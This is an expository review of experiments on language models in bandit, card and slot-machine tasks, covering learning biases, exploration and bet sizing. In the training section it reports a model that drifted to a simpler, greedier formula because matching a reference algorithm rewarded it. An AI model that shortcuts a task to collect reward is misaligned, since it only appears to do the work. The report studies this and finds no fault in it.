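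Attitude to risk can't explain these errors, because every machine's payoffs had the same standard deviation of $1. A lack of information can't explain them either, since the models always saw both payoffs. Habit is also an unlikely cause, as the prompt did not say which machines the model had chosen before. How well the models used the payoffs depended on the prompt. Asking for estimates helped both models. Listing each payoff on a separate line, without round numbers, alone led GPT-4 Turbo to choose the higher-paying machine in 80% to 100% of runs, but it made little difference to Llama.

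Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, extended the test to five bandit tasks and four models, with 1,200 runs. Stating the comparisons raised accuracy from 75% to 82% in the learning phase but lowered it from 77% to 73% in the transfer test. The models chose former pair winners more often than a perfect player would in two of the five tasks with the plain list, and in four with the comparisons.

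To measure the bias, Hayes and colleagues replaced *r* in the learning rule with a weighted average:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value is the payoff's position between the lowest and highest payoffs so far, on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative value is the payoff's position among those of the current round, so in a pair the better machine gets 1 and the worse one gets 0. The fitted ω averaged 0.13 with the plain list and 0.26 with comparisons.

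Even these small weights can change choices. For the eight machines in the first study, ignoring random variation in payoffs, the $18 machine has a value of (1 − ω)/7 + ω and the $21 machine a value of 2(1 − ω)/7. The $18 machine therefore has the higher value when ω exceeds 1/8. Reversing a $9 difference requires ω above 3/10, and reversing a $15 difference requires ω above 5/12. This fits GPT-4 Turbo's results with the plain list, where most of its errors were on the $3 differences.

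Hayes and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B without any chat training, and suggest that the bias can come from learning to predict text. When prompts spelled out the comparisons, Gemma chose the option that had won in its earlier pair 91% of the time, against 62.5% for a perfect player. With a plain list, it chose that option 61% of the time, so the evidence for a bias in this model comes only from the prompts with comparisons.

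All these models are now old, and no one seems to have published a transfer test of a recent reasoning model. Estimating the payoffs first nearly removed the bias, so a model that does this without being told would probably show little of it.

### Stronger learning from good news

The learning rule can also have two learning rates, α⁺ for payoffs better than expected and α⁻ for payoffs worse than expected. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) fitted both rates to the choices of Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, in a 96-visit casino game much like the one in *CogBench*. Over 50 runs, α⁺ averaged 0.87 and α⁻ 0.10. People show a similar but weaker asymmetry.

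With these two rates, the five payoffs in the first table produce an estimate of 0.90, although the machine paid only three times out of five. In the long run, the estimate averages 0.74 for a machine that pays 25% of the time and 0.96 for one that pays 75% of the time. The player can still choose well between the two machines, but it will overrate both compared with a sure payment. On the slot machine in Lee and colleagues' experiment, a player with these rates would come to expect a profit of $1.37 per dollar staked instead of a loss of 10 cents. It would appear to seek risk even if it were risk-neutral. Claude's rates might well have been different in that game, though.

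Schubert and colleagues found two more patterns that people also show. When Claude saw the payoffs of both machines, it learned more from bad news than from good news about the machine it had not chosen. When told that someone else had played, it learned equally from good and bad news.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric learning is rational in these tasks, so these patterns are not necessarily errors. The team trained small neural networks only to earn as much as possible in the games. The networks did better than both Claude and people, yet fits to the networks' choices showed the same three patterns.

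Godara's work suggests that the asymmetry may not exist. Godara simulated a player who learns correctly from full feedback and gives good and bad news equal weight, then fitted constant learning rates to its choices. The fitted rates still showed the asymmetry. The player's estimates change less and less over time, so it switches between machines less often than a player with constant, equal rates would. A rule with constant rates can match these steady choices by giving little weight to bad news about the chosen machine. Godara notes that a tendency to repeat past choices can produce the same false result.

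Schubert and colleagues compared a rule with one learning rate to a rule with two, but kept the rates constant in both. Their trained networks should learn almost as well as possible, much like the player that Godara simulated. The networks' optimism may therefore come from the fitting method, and Claude's may too. Godara analysed simulated players and human data, so nobody has yet shown this for a language model.

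The second study by Hayes and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. With the plain list, the fitted learning rate was also higher for outcomes that supported the model's choice (0.48) than for those that did not (0.17). In their first study, the history did not show which machine the model had chosen. If the same was true of the second, the models could hardly have favoured their own choices while learning, so something else must explain the difference.

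*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people and models use evidence when there is nothing to win or lose along the way. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the odd button. A perfect player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people and the best models succeeded in about 61%. To measure how well players used the evidence, Guiomar and colleagues compared each final answer with the best answer available from the same presses. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the drop in success rate caused by poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points. It helped much less with deciding which buttons to press. Because individual presses don't win or lose anything, the game can't show whether models still learn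 more from wins than from losses.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 play 80 rounds of the card task and compared them with 120 people. The models saw their full history in every prompt and gave reasons for each choice. Decks C and D make the same profit on average, but C gives a small penalty on half of draws, while D gives a large penalty on a tenth of draws.

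All five models scored better than people, GPT-4o by 1.1 standard deviations and the others by 2.0 to 2.5. All but GPT-4o came close to two standard bandit algorithms. The table shows the last ten rounds, with the usual net score in percentage points. The last four columns show averages of numbers that Li and colleagues fitted to the choices.

| Player | Deck C (%) | Deck D (%) | Net score | Memory | Choice consistency | Outcome sensitivity | Loss aversion |
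|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 | 29 | 23.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 44 | 42.2 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9 | 88 | 94.3 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 57 | 93.0 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| o4-mini | 80 | 15 | 91.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 39 | 94.5 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

After 70 rounds of practice, people still took nearly four in ten cards from the losing decks. Li and colleagues conclude that the frequency of penalties matters more to models than to people. If so, it affects the models in different ways. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini preferred the deck with rare penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek preferred the one with frequent penalties.

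The penalties in D cause nine times as much variance as those in C, if C's penalties are all equal and the two decks' penalties add up to the same total. Claude's preference for D could then be a taste for risk, and o4-mini's preference for C a dislike of it. Early luck would explain Claude's preference equally well. The first few draws usually bring no penalty from D but are likely to bring one from C, and a player who then settles on D has little reason to return to C. GPT-4o preferred D in all 19 variations of the prompt, which included doubled scores, a medical setting and role-play. Li and colleagues did not run these variations on the other models.

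Li and colleagues call the number in the "Memory" column the learning rate, but it works in the opposite way to α. In their formula, the player multiplies the value of every deck by this number after each round, then adds the new outcome to the value of the deck it drew from, so a higher number means a longer memory. After ten rounds, an outcome keeps 3% of its weight for people, 21% for GPT-4o, 55% for Claude and 80% for DeepSeek. These figures imply that people weighed recent and past outcomes less evenly than the models did, although Li and colleagues write the opposite.

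Long memory seems to conflict with the habit of choosing whichever option paid more last time, but the two studies used different models, and the models in Horowitz and Plonsky's games saw the payoffs of both options. The fit may also overstate how much the models remember. Because the values add up, a profitable deck gains value each time the player draws from it, so a language model that just repeats its choices could look like one that remembers everything.

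Outcome sensitivity is the power to which the formula raises each gain or loss. For people, the value is 0.32, so a penalty ten times as large counts only about twice as much, compared with almost nine times as much for Claude. This may explain much of the difference in scores, since a player has to give large penalties enough weight to see that deck B loses money. Choice consistency multiplies values that sensitivity has already scaled, so the same consistency figure can go with different behavior. Gemini and people have the same figure, but Gemini's choices followed its estimates far more closely.

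The results for loss aversion are weaker. A value of 1 means that losses and gains count equally. DeepSeek's 1.87 is well above the human average of 1.10, but Claude's and Gemini's values are close to that average, and GPT-4o gave losses less weight than gains. People varied widely, and their median was only 0.59, so the typical person in this experiment also gave losses less weight than gains.

The models may also have recognised the game. Psychologists introduced it in 1994, and a model trained on text about it could avoid the decks with high rewards without learning from its draws. In their reworded version, Li and colleagues replaced the decks with treasure chests and rotated the order of the options. But their instructions kept the original's four options, loan of 2,000 points and hint that some options are worse than others. They do not report asking the models whether they recognised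 the game.

The learning curves are some evidence that the models did not know from the start which decks were good. A straight line fitted to the share of good draws rises by about 0.4 percentage points per round for people, 0.5 for GPT-4o and 0.8 to 1.0 for the other four models. Those four therefore improved by 60 to 80 points over 80 rounds, which would be impossible if they had played well from the first round. They could still have recognised the game after the first large penalty. A stronger test would make the decks with high rewards the best in the long run too, because a model that relied on memory of the usual game would then avoid the best decks. Simplifying the game also makes it harder to recognise, but *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) uses a single choice between two described paths, which leaves no room for learning from draws.

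### Fitting risk and learning together

Unlike the fits to the card task, a foraging game in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate number for attitude to risk. In each of 120 rounds, the player chooses one of nine locations. Location *x* gives *x*² points unless a predator attacks, in which case the player loses 10 points. Attacks are more likely at locations that give more points, and the player has to learn how likely from experience. Okada and colleagues compared 100 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with 764 people.

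Llama was more cautious than people. In the second half of the game, its average location was 4.3, compared with 4.9 for people, and predators attacked it in 24% of rounds, compared with 33% for people. It still earned about as many points per round, 11.6 compared with 11.4 for people.

The fit assumes that players learn the chance of escaping attack at each location, *V*, with a learning rate that falls over time. They then value a location with reward *r* as

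*V* × *r*^θ − (1 − *V*) × 10^θ

A player with θ = 1 is risk-neutral, and a player with a lower θ is risk-averse. At θ = 0.65, a reward of 25 points counts 1.8 times as much as a loss of 10, instead of 2.5 times. The average θ was 0.65 for Llama and 0.74 for people, so by this measure both were risk-averse, Llama slightly more so. Llama also learned faster, with an average starting learning rate of 0.71 versus 0.53 for people. These differences are small compared with the variation among people.

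These numbers describe a player only if the formula is roughly right. Okada and colleagues also put short descriptions of an attitude to risk in Llama's prompt. A description that favoured bold choices gave an average θ of 1.40 and a learning rate of 0.45, while one that gave risk and safety equal weight gave 0.70 and 0.89. Neither description mentioned learning, so either the wording changed how Llama learned or the fit could not fully separate learning from attitude to risk. The fit also gives every player the same β of 5, so any difference in how consistent players are has to show up in the other numbers.

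With the two most cautious descriptions, all 100 copies of Llama stayed at location 1, the safest, in every round, and the fit set both θ and the learning rate to zero. But we can't tell how fast Llama learns from these rounds, because its choices never changed.

Fits are more useful when competing rules predict different choices, as in the transfer test by Hayes and colleagues. A rule with only absolute values and two learning rates reproduced some of the preference for former pair winners, but could not reproduce all of it. This shortfall is better evidence for relative valuation than a high ω alone.

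The description that Okada and colleagues label "averse" instructs Llama to treat the option with the highest average payoff as the best choice and to weigh gains and losses evenly. A player who followed it would be risk-neutral, yet the fitted θ was only 0.33. Llama may have ignored the instruction, or it may have followed it while overestimating the danger, in which case a belief would look like a preference. The fit can't distinguish the two because it calculates *V* from past outcomes instead of measuring what the model believes. Researchers could ask Llama to estimate the chance of an attack before each choice, but this might change the choice, as asking for estimates did in the slot machine experiments.

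## How much models explore

In Okada and colleagues' foraging game, the most cautious copies of Llama stayed at the safest location throughout, so they got no feedback on how dangerous the other locations were. The same can happen to any player with partial feedback if it never tries options that look worse. The standard bandit algorithms differ in how often they try such options.

### Greedy choice, UCB and Thompson sampling

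Suppose a player has won 14 points from 20 presses of button A and two points from four presses of button B. The averages are 0.70 and 0.50. A greedy player presses A and keeps pressing it unless its average drops below 0.50.

UCB calculates its bonus for less-tried buttons with a formula. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, use a common version, in which the player presses the button *a* with the highest value of

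*Q*(*a*) + *C* × √(log *t* / *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the button's average payoff, *N*(*a*) is the number of times the player has pressed it, *t* is the total number of presses, and *C* sets the size of the bonus. With *C* = 0.5, A scores 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 and B scores 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the player presses B. If B pays nothing, its score falls to 0.80 and the player returns to A. But B's bonus grows while the player isn't pressing it, because *t* rises and *N*(B) does not. The bonus rises from 0.40 after 25 total presses to 0.48 after 100 and 0.59 after 1,000, so a UCB player never gives up on a button permanently.

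Thompson sampling explores by chance instead of adding a bonus. For each button, the player works out how probable every possible win rate is, given the record. It draws one win rate at random for each button according to those probabilities and presses the button with the highest draw. With the record above, B's draw will beat A's 21% of the time if the player began by treating all win rates as equally likely. More evidence narrows the range of plausible win rates, so the player presses the worse button less often over time.

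### Locking onto the worse button

A greedy player, who always presses the button with the highest average payoff so far, can get stuck on the worse of two buttons. For example, one button might pay a point 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. If the player tries each once, there is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 probability that the better button pays nothing and the worse one pays, which makes their averages 0 and 1. From then on, the player always presses the worse button, because its average includes a win and so stays above the better button's average of 0.

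The true share of lock-ins is higher than 16%. In another 24% of games, neither button pays on the first try. A player who breaks ties at random will then settle on whichever button pays first, which is the worse one 40% of the time. That brings the total to almost 26%, and some of the games where both buttons pay on the first try also end in lock-ins.

Extra buttons make a lock-in more likely. In the main game of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, with one 60% button and four 40% buttons, the best button has a 35% chance of failing on its only try while at least one other button pays. They simulated 1,000 games of 100 rounds, and in 48% of the games the greedy algorithm never pressed the best button after round 50.

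### The hot stove effect

When the options differ in risk, the same mechanism can look like a dislike of risk. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. A player who repeats what has worked soon drops an option that starts badly, and then gets no evidence to correct the low estimate. If an option starts too well, the player keeps taking it and the estimate falls to its true value, so only underestimates last. They mostly affect risky and unfamiliar options, because a sure payment can't have an unlucky start.

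Suppose option A always pays 5, and option B pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. A risk-neutral player has no reason to prefer either. Suppose such a player knows what A pays, starts with B, and stays with B as long as its average payoff is at least 5. Half of these players get 0 on their first try and leave B for good. The rest leave as soon as they have had more zeros than tens. After 10 rounds 75% have left, and after 100 rounds 92% have. An observer would conclude that nearly all of these risk-neutral players dislike risk.

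Denrell developed the theory in *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), and found that even a player who learns optimally can come to prefer the sure payment. The effect can reverse when an option usually pays a little and occasionally loses a lot. Such an option tends to start well, so a risk-neutral player may stay with it and appear to seek risk. Players take more risks when they see the payoffs of options they didn't take, because they can keep correcting their estimate of an option they have abandoned. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) extended the result to players who take a poor-looking option less often instead of dropping it, and found that they still underestimate it on average.

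No one appears to have published a direct test of the hot stove effect in language models. Horowitz and Plonsky's lotteries gave full feedback, and the buttons in the five-button game all have the same variance, so neither task could show the effect. A direct test would offer a model options like A and B above and compare its choices under partial and full feedback.

### GPT-4 and the five buttons

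Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2024, and varied the prompt in five ways:

- the options were buttons to press or advertisements to show;
- the instructions were neutral or hinted that the player should balance exploration and exploitation;
- the history was a list of all rounds or a summary with the number of presses and average payoff of each button;
- the model named one button or gave a probability for each;
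- the model answered directly or reasoned first.

These choices give 32 prompts. The team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word.

Payoffs over 100 rounds were too noisy to distinguish skill from luck. For example, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt earned more than UCB in the median game, even though it often kept pressing a bad button. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for two signs that a player would do poorly in a longer game. In a suffix failure, the player never presses the best button in the second half of the game. In a uniform-like failure, it presses all the buttons about equally often.

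The table shows results for GPT-4 from ten games per prompt, at temperature 0 unless stated. The "evenness" column is five times the share of presses that went to the least-used button, so 100% means the player pressed all five buttons equally.

| Player | Suffix failures (%) | Evenness (%) | Pressed the button with the best average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 28 | 62 |
| UCB | 2 | 18 | 76 |
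| Greedy | 48 | 5 | 100 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50 | 3 | 52 |
| Basic prompt, temperature 1 | 40 | 4 | 46 |
| Basic prompt with summary | 60 | 7 | 99 |
| Basic prompt with hint | 70 | 5 | 59 |
| Basic prompt, answer as probabilities | 0 | 41 | 45 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 30 | 9 | 93 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, answer as probabilities | 0 | 49 | 49 |
| Hint, summary and reasoning, with a reminder to reason | 0 | 33 | 69 |

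GPT-4 avoided both failures with only one prompt, which combined the button setting, the hint, the summary and step-by-step reasoning, and ended with a reminder to reason. With the two prompts that asked for probabilities, it had no suffix failures but spread its presses too evenly. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4, and no prompt worked for either.

Ten games are too few to rank the prompts in detail. The researchers ran the successful prompt for another 40 games of 200 rounds, and also tried a version with the full list instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of games with the summary (about one game) and 12% with the full list (about five). A gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the summary was essential. The basic prompt failed much more clearly. In 20 games of 500 rounds, GPT-4 had suffix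 failures in more than 60%, and its payoffs were well below those of the standard algorithms.

In a typical game with the basic prompt, GPT-4 either found the best button quickly and stayed with it, or hardly ever pressed it. *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (2024) also reports that a model's choices in bandit tasks quickly become less varied, before the model has enough evidence to settle on one option.

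### Reading the record and acting on it

A model can keep choosing a bad button because it misreads the record of past payoffs or because it reads the record correctly but stops exploring. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested separately whether models read the record correctly. They gave models a list of payoffs from five buttons, with the same number of payoffs for each, and asked which button had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made mistakes, and made more of them when the list was longer or the top two averages were closer.

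Misreading the record probably explains part of GPT-4's behaviour in the five-button game. It pressed the button with the best average so far in only 52% of rounds when given the plain list, but in 99% when given the summary. With the summary, it read the record correctly and played almost perfectly greedily, but it still had suffix failures in 60% of games.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports the same greediness in three sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. In 50-round games with ten buttons, the version with 2 billion parameters tried four buttons on average when it reasoned before choosing, and the versions with 9 and 27 billion tried 6.5. Without reasoning, all three tried about 2.5. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth round. If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, a model that tries 6.5 on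 average will miss it in 35% of games. With 20 buttons, the two larger models tried nine.

The smallest Gemma also had a cruder problem, a tendency to press whichever button appeared most often in its history, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They tested for it by giving models histories of random choices with the last choice repeated up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model pressed the most frequent button 96% of the time, even if it paid badly. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly pressed the button that had paid best.

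Schmied and colleagues tested whether the largest Gemma fails because it doesn't know a better method. They asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and then choose. Its calculations pointed to the right button 87% of the time, but it pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best-scoring button among those it had already tried. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing gap", and a similar gap between plan and execution appears when models bet on football.

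The definitions make the gap narrower than it sounds. If the model has tried every button, the best-scoring button overall is also the best among those it has tried, so pressing it counts as correct. The 58% must therefore come from rounds in which the rule pointed to an untried button. UCB always ranks untried buttons first, so many of the correct calculations may have required little more than noticing that a button had no record. In those rounds, Gemma identified an untried button as the right choice but still pressed a familiar one.

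When the experimenters made Gemma try every button once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter version almost matched UCB. Schmied and colleagues conclude that the model chooses well once it has enough information, but the experiment's 50 rounds are too few to be sure. In a similar five-button game, Chen and colleagues found that a greedy player and UCB both averaged 0.91 points per round over the first 50 rounds, and the greedy player fell behind only later. Gemma would therefore also look nearly optimal after 50 rounds if it tried every button once and then chose greedily.

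### Newer models

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between Planet X and Planet Y for 100 rounds. In one version, both planets yielded gold 25% of the time. In the other, X yielded it 75% of the time and Y 25%. The models played each version 200 times at each of four settings for randomness. The table gives the results, in percent, for the least random setting.

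| Model | 25/25: games with at least 80% of visits to one planet | 25/25: switched after a loss | 75/25: visits to X | 75/25: switched after a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 97 | 3 | 95 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 95 | 3 | 98 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 9 | 96 | 10 |

A player choosing between two 25% planets loses about 75 times in a game and, at a switching rate of 3%, changes planets only about twice. Switching so rarely did not hurt the models' results here because the planets were equally good, but the models had no way to determine this. Averages over many games would hide how rarely a model switches. At one setting, DeepSeek divided its visits exactly evenly between the planets overall, because it spent some games almost entirely on X and others almost entirely on Y. People also divided their visits about evenly, but within each game.

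The high scores in the 75/25 version are weaker evidence of learning than they appear, because the models nearly always visited X first and X was always the better planet. A model that always chose X would have scored slightly higher than all three. Wang and colleagues did not report a version in which Y was better, which would show whether the models can leave a bad first choice. They also limited each answer to a single letter, so the results are for models that couldn't reason before choosing.

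Guiomar and colleagues designed a game in which the player looks for the one button that usually shows red, and exploring carries no penalty. The best strategy is to press whichever button is most likely at that point to be the red one. Extended reasoning reduced models' losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0 percentage points, far less than it reduced their losses from poor use of the evidence. Every model lost more than people did through badly chosen presses, although several matched or beat people at drawing the conclusion from the evidence.

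Here the models tended to spread their presses too widely. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 chose buttons almost without regard to the evidence, and the button it pressed had about a 25% chance of being the odd one, no better than a random pick. With extended reasoning, this rose to 61% by the end of long games. Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b wrote about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (words or parts of words) when deciding on presses and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer, yet its presses improved less than its answers did.

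GPT-4.1 and Gemma explored too little, while GPT-5 without extended reasoning made choices that were too scattered, so not all these models were greedy. None of them adjusted their choices well to what they still needed to learn. No one appears to have published similar experiments on models after the GPT-5 generation.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, tested whether a record of a failed move makes a model avoid repeating it. The tests used eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on the puzzle Sokoban and the board games Connect Four and Othello. Each transcript showed a move, a message that it had failed, and then the same position again. Gumaan checked whether the model's most probable answer was the failed move.

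The effect of a failed move depended on how attractive the move had been to the model. When Gumaan chose the failed move, usually by altering a correct one, the models repeated it on 23% of items, compared with 12% when the transcript did not contain the attempt. Much of the increase came from the move appearing in the transcript, since a neutral message had nearly the same effect as one saying that the move had failed. Models became less likely to choose moves they had considered likely after those moves failed, but they still repeated 38% of them. Telling the models not to repeat failed moves made no difference.

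These results only partly apply to bandits. The increase was clear for illegal moves but not for legal moves that lost, and an unlucky press is more like a losing move. Even a good button often gives no reward, so pressing it again can be right. The models were also about as small as the Gemma that copied frequent choices, and the largest Gemma mostly did not copy them.

### What training changes

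Researchers have tried to teach exploration in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as games played by the UCB algorithm. In reinforcement learning, the model plays many games itself, and training makes it more likely to repeat the choices that earned more reward.

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma models with reinforcement learning. Regret fell in both, and the smallest model tried about 12% more of the buttons. In histories with up to ten repetitions, it copied the frequent choice 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still copied often after many repetitions. Adding an extra point for each untried button during training helped more, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Supervised fine-tuning on games played by UCB brought regret close to UCB's own.

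Chen and colleagues examined what such models learn. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on 50-round games and tested them on 300-round games. The prompt always included a summary of presses and average payoffs. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter version in 64 games with five buttons whose payoffs vary around different averages.

| Player | Average payoff | Pressed the best button (%) | Pressed the button with the best average so far (%) | Never pressed the best button after round 150 (%) |
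|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.01 | 71.7 | 98.3 | 25.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 78.5 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6 | 95.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, untrained on bandits | 0.79 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, trained on UCB examples | 1.05 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen, rewarded with its payoffs | 1.01 | 79.8 | 91.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 85.7 | 97.0 | 9.4 |

Training brought Qwen's payoffs up to those of the standard algorithms. The original model never permanently abandoned the best button, but it often pressed poor ones. The trained versions pressed poor buttons less often but sometimes abandoned the best one early. Chen and colleagues warn that a good average payoff can hide such failures. The trained models and UCB differ by only three games, though, with six failures (9.4%) against three (4.7%). The rise from no failures before training is better evidence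 that training increases such failures.

The model that earned rewards for matching UCB shows how this can happen. In 98% of its written reasoning, it used a formula close to

*Q*(*a*) + *C* × √(log(*N*(*a*) + 1) / *N*(*a*))

This resembles UCB but leaves out the total number of presses. For button B in the earlier example, after five presses and with *C* = 0.5, the bonus stays at 0.30 for as long as the player ignores the button. Under UCB it would have reached 0.59 by the thousandth press. A player can therefore abandon a button after poor early results and never return to it, which is the mechanism behind the hot stove effect. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether this mechanism made the model avoid risky options.

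Early in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest that it drifted to the simpler version because of the reward. Late in a game, UCB nearly always presses the button with the best average, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching UCB by choosing greedily.

A version of Qwen trained to imitate UCB examples with payoffs of only 0 and 1 miscalculated when it later received negative payoffs, and often ignored its own results. The version trained with rewards for matching UCB handled new kinds of payoff better.

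### Wording, summaries and temperature

Small changes in the instructions can affect how much a model explores. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models to maximise their reward either "by pulling the arm" most likely to win or "by finding out which arm" that was. With the first wording, the models often committed early to a poor arm. The second wording improved exploration considerably, and GPT-4 then had the lowest regret of the four. With two arms, GPT-4 was competitive with the standard algorithms when the win rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20.

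The hint in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' prompts did not help by itself. GPT-4 had suffix failures in seven of ten games with the hint and five of ten without it. This hint explicitly mentioned the need to balance exploration and exploitation, so mentioning exploration more directly isn't necessarily more effective. A model that can't work out the averages from a long list may also gain little from advice about how to use them.

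A summary removes that difficulty, but with GPT-4 it worked only when combined with the hint and the reasoning. Models that read a list as accurately as GPT-5-mini should need a summary less, at least in simple games. Harris and Slivkins found that accuracy still fell in larger problems where the best choice also depended on changing circumstances. Two numbers per button are not an adequate summary of those problems.

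*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) also tested models with feedback in words instead of numbers, but its results are unreliable. The models were told only whether they had earned a token. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B picked the better of two slot machines 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling. The better machine was apparently always machine 2, so a preference for the number 2 could produce this score. The reported reward is also implausible. Qwen3-4B supposedly earned 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, but the better machine pays only 65% of the time, so choosing it every round would yield about 8,125.

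Raising the temperature has done little to make models explore in most experiments. Horowitz and Plonsky found hardly any effect in their lotteries, and Harris and Slivkins found no significant effect on how well models picked the best option. In the five-button game, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4's suffix failures from five games in ten to four with the basic prompt. If a model gives one button nearly all the probability, sampling at temperature 1 will still pick that button nearly every time.

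Higher temperatures make models switch more often, but not necessarily to the options they know least about. Thompson sampling is also random, but it tries a button more often when past results leave more uncertainty about it. Temperature adds randomness regardless of how often the model has tried each option. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.5 switched planets after 51% of losses and 32% of wins in the 75/25 game. Its visits to the better planet fell from 98% to 65%, and its average winnings fell from 74 rewards per game to 50. The extra visits to the worse planet account for most of the drop in winnings. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2% of the total.

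## Bet size and stopping in slot-machine games

Most bandit games last a fixed number of rounds, but models can quit Lee and colleagues' slot-machine game at any time. Some kept betting until they had lost their $100.

### The best stake on a losing machine

The machine pays three times the stake 30% of the time, so it keeps 10% of each bet on average. No pattern of bets can change this percentage, because each spin is independent of the ones before it. The player controls only the total amount staked, and the expected loss is a tenth of that total.

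The Kelly formula, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of a balance to stake on a repeated bet so that the balance grows as fast as possible in the long run:

*f* = (*bp* − *q*) / *b*

Here *p* is the chance of winning, *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance of losing, and *b* is the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, which is 2 on this machine. If the machine paid out 40% of the time, the formula would give (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.10, a stake of 10% of the balance. At 30% it gives (0.6 − 0.7)/2 = −0.05. A negative stake would mean taking the casino's side of the bet, which the game doesn't allow, so a player who wants money should stake nothing, as a risk-neutral player would.

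Kelly's advice and risk-neutral play differ when the odds favour the player. In the box game of Li and colleagues, the player bets on the colour of the box that hides a coin. If a correct guess wins the amount staked, Kelly's stake is 20% of the player's score when six of the ten boxes are the same colour and 80% when nine are. A risk-neutral player bets the maximum of 95% in both cases. People raised their bets as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% whatever the odds, and Claude always bet more than 60%.

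### Bankruptcy in six models

Lee and colleagues first posted their slot-machine experiment in 2025, with four commercial models. The NeurIPS 2026 version adds two open-weight models and several controls. The model had to bet $10 each time in half of the games and could bet any amount from $5 to $100 in the other half.

The prompt could also contain any combination of five extra statements, which makes 32 prompts:

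- set your own target and follow it;
- maximise your reward;
- a hidden pattern may exist (in fact there is none);
- a win pays three times the stake;
- the win rate is 30%.

Each model played 50 games with each combination of prompt and betting rule, or 1,600 games per rule. In the table, all columns after the first two describe the games with free stakes.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stakes (%) | Bankrupt, free stakes (%) | Average rounds | Average bet ($) | Total staked per game ($) | Average loss ($) |
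|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 21.3 | 5.5 | 24 | 128 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 11 | 82 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 48.1 | 3.9 | 45 | 177 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 20.5 | 27.5 | 18 | 483 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 | 72.3 | 28.5 | 20 | 570 | 60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 24 | 182 | 17 |

The experimental design partly explains the large gap between the two betting rules. A player with $100 has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt, but the models left after two to nine rounds on average.

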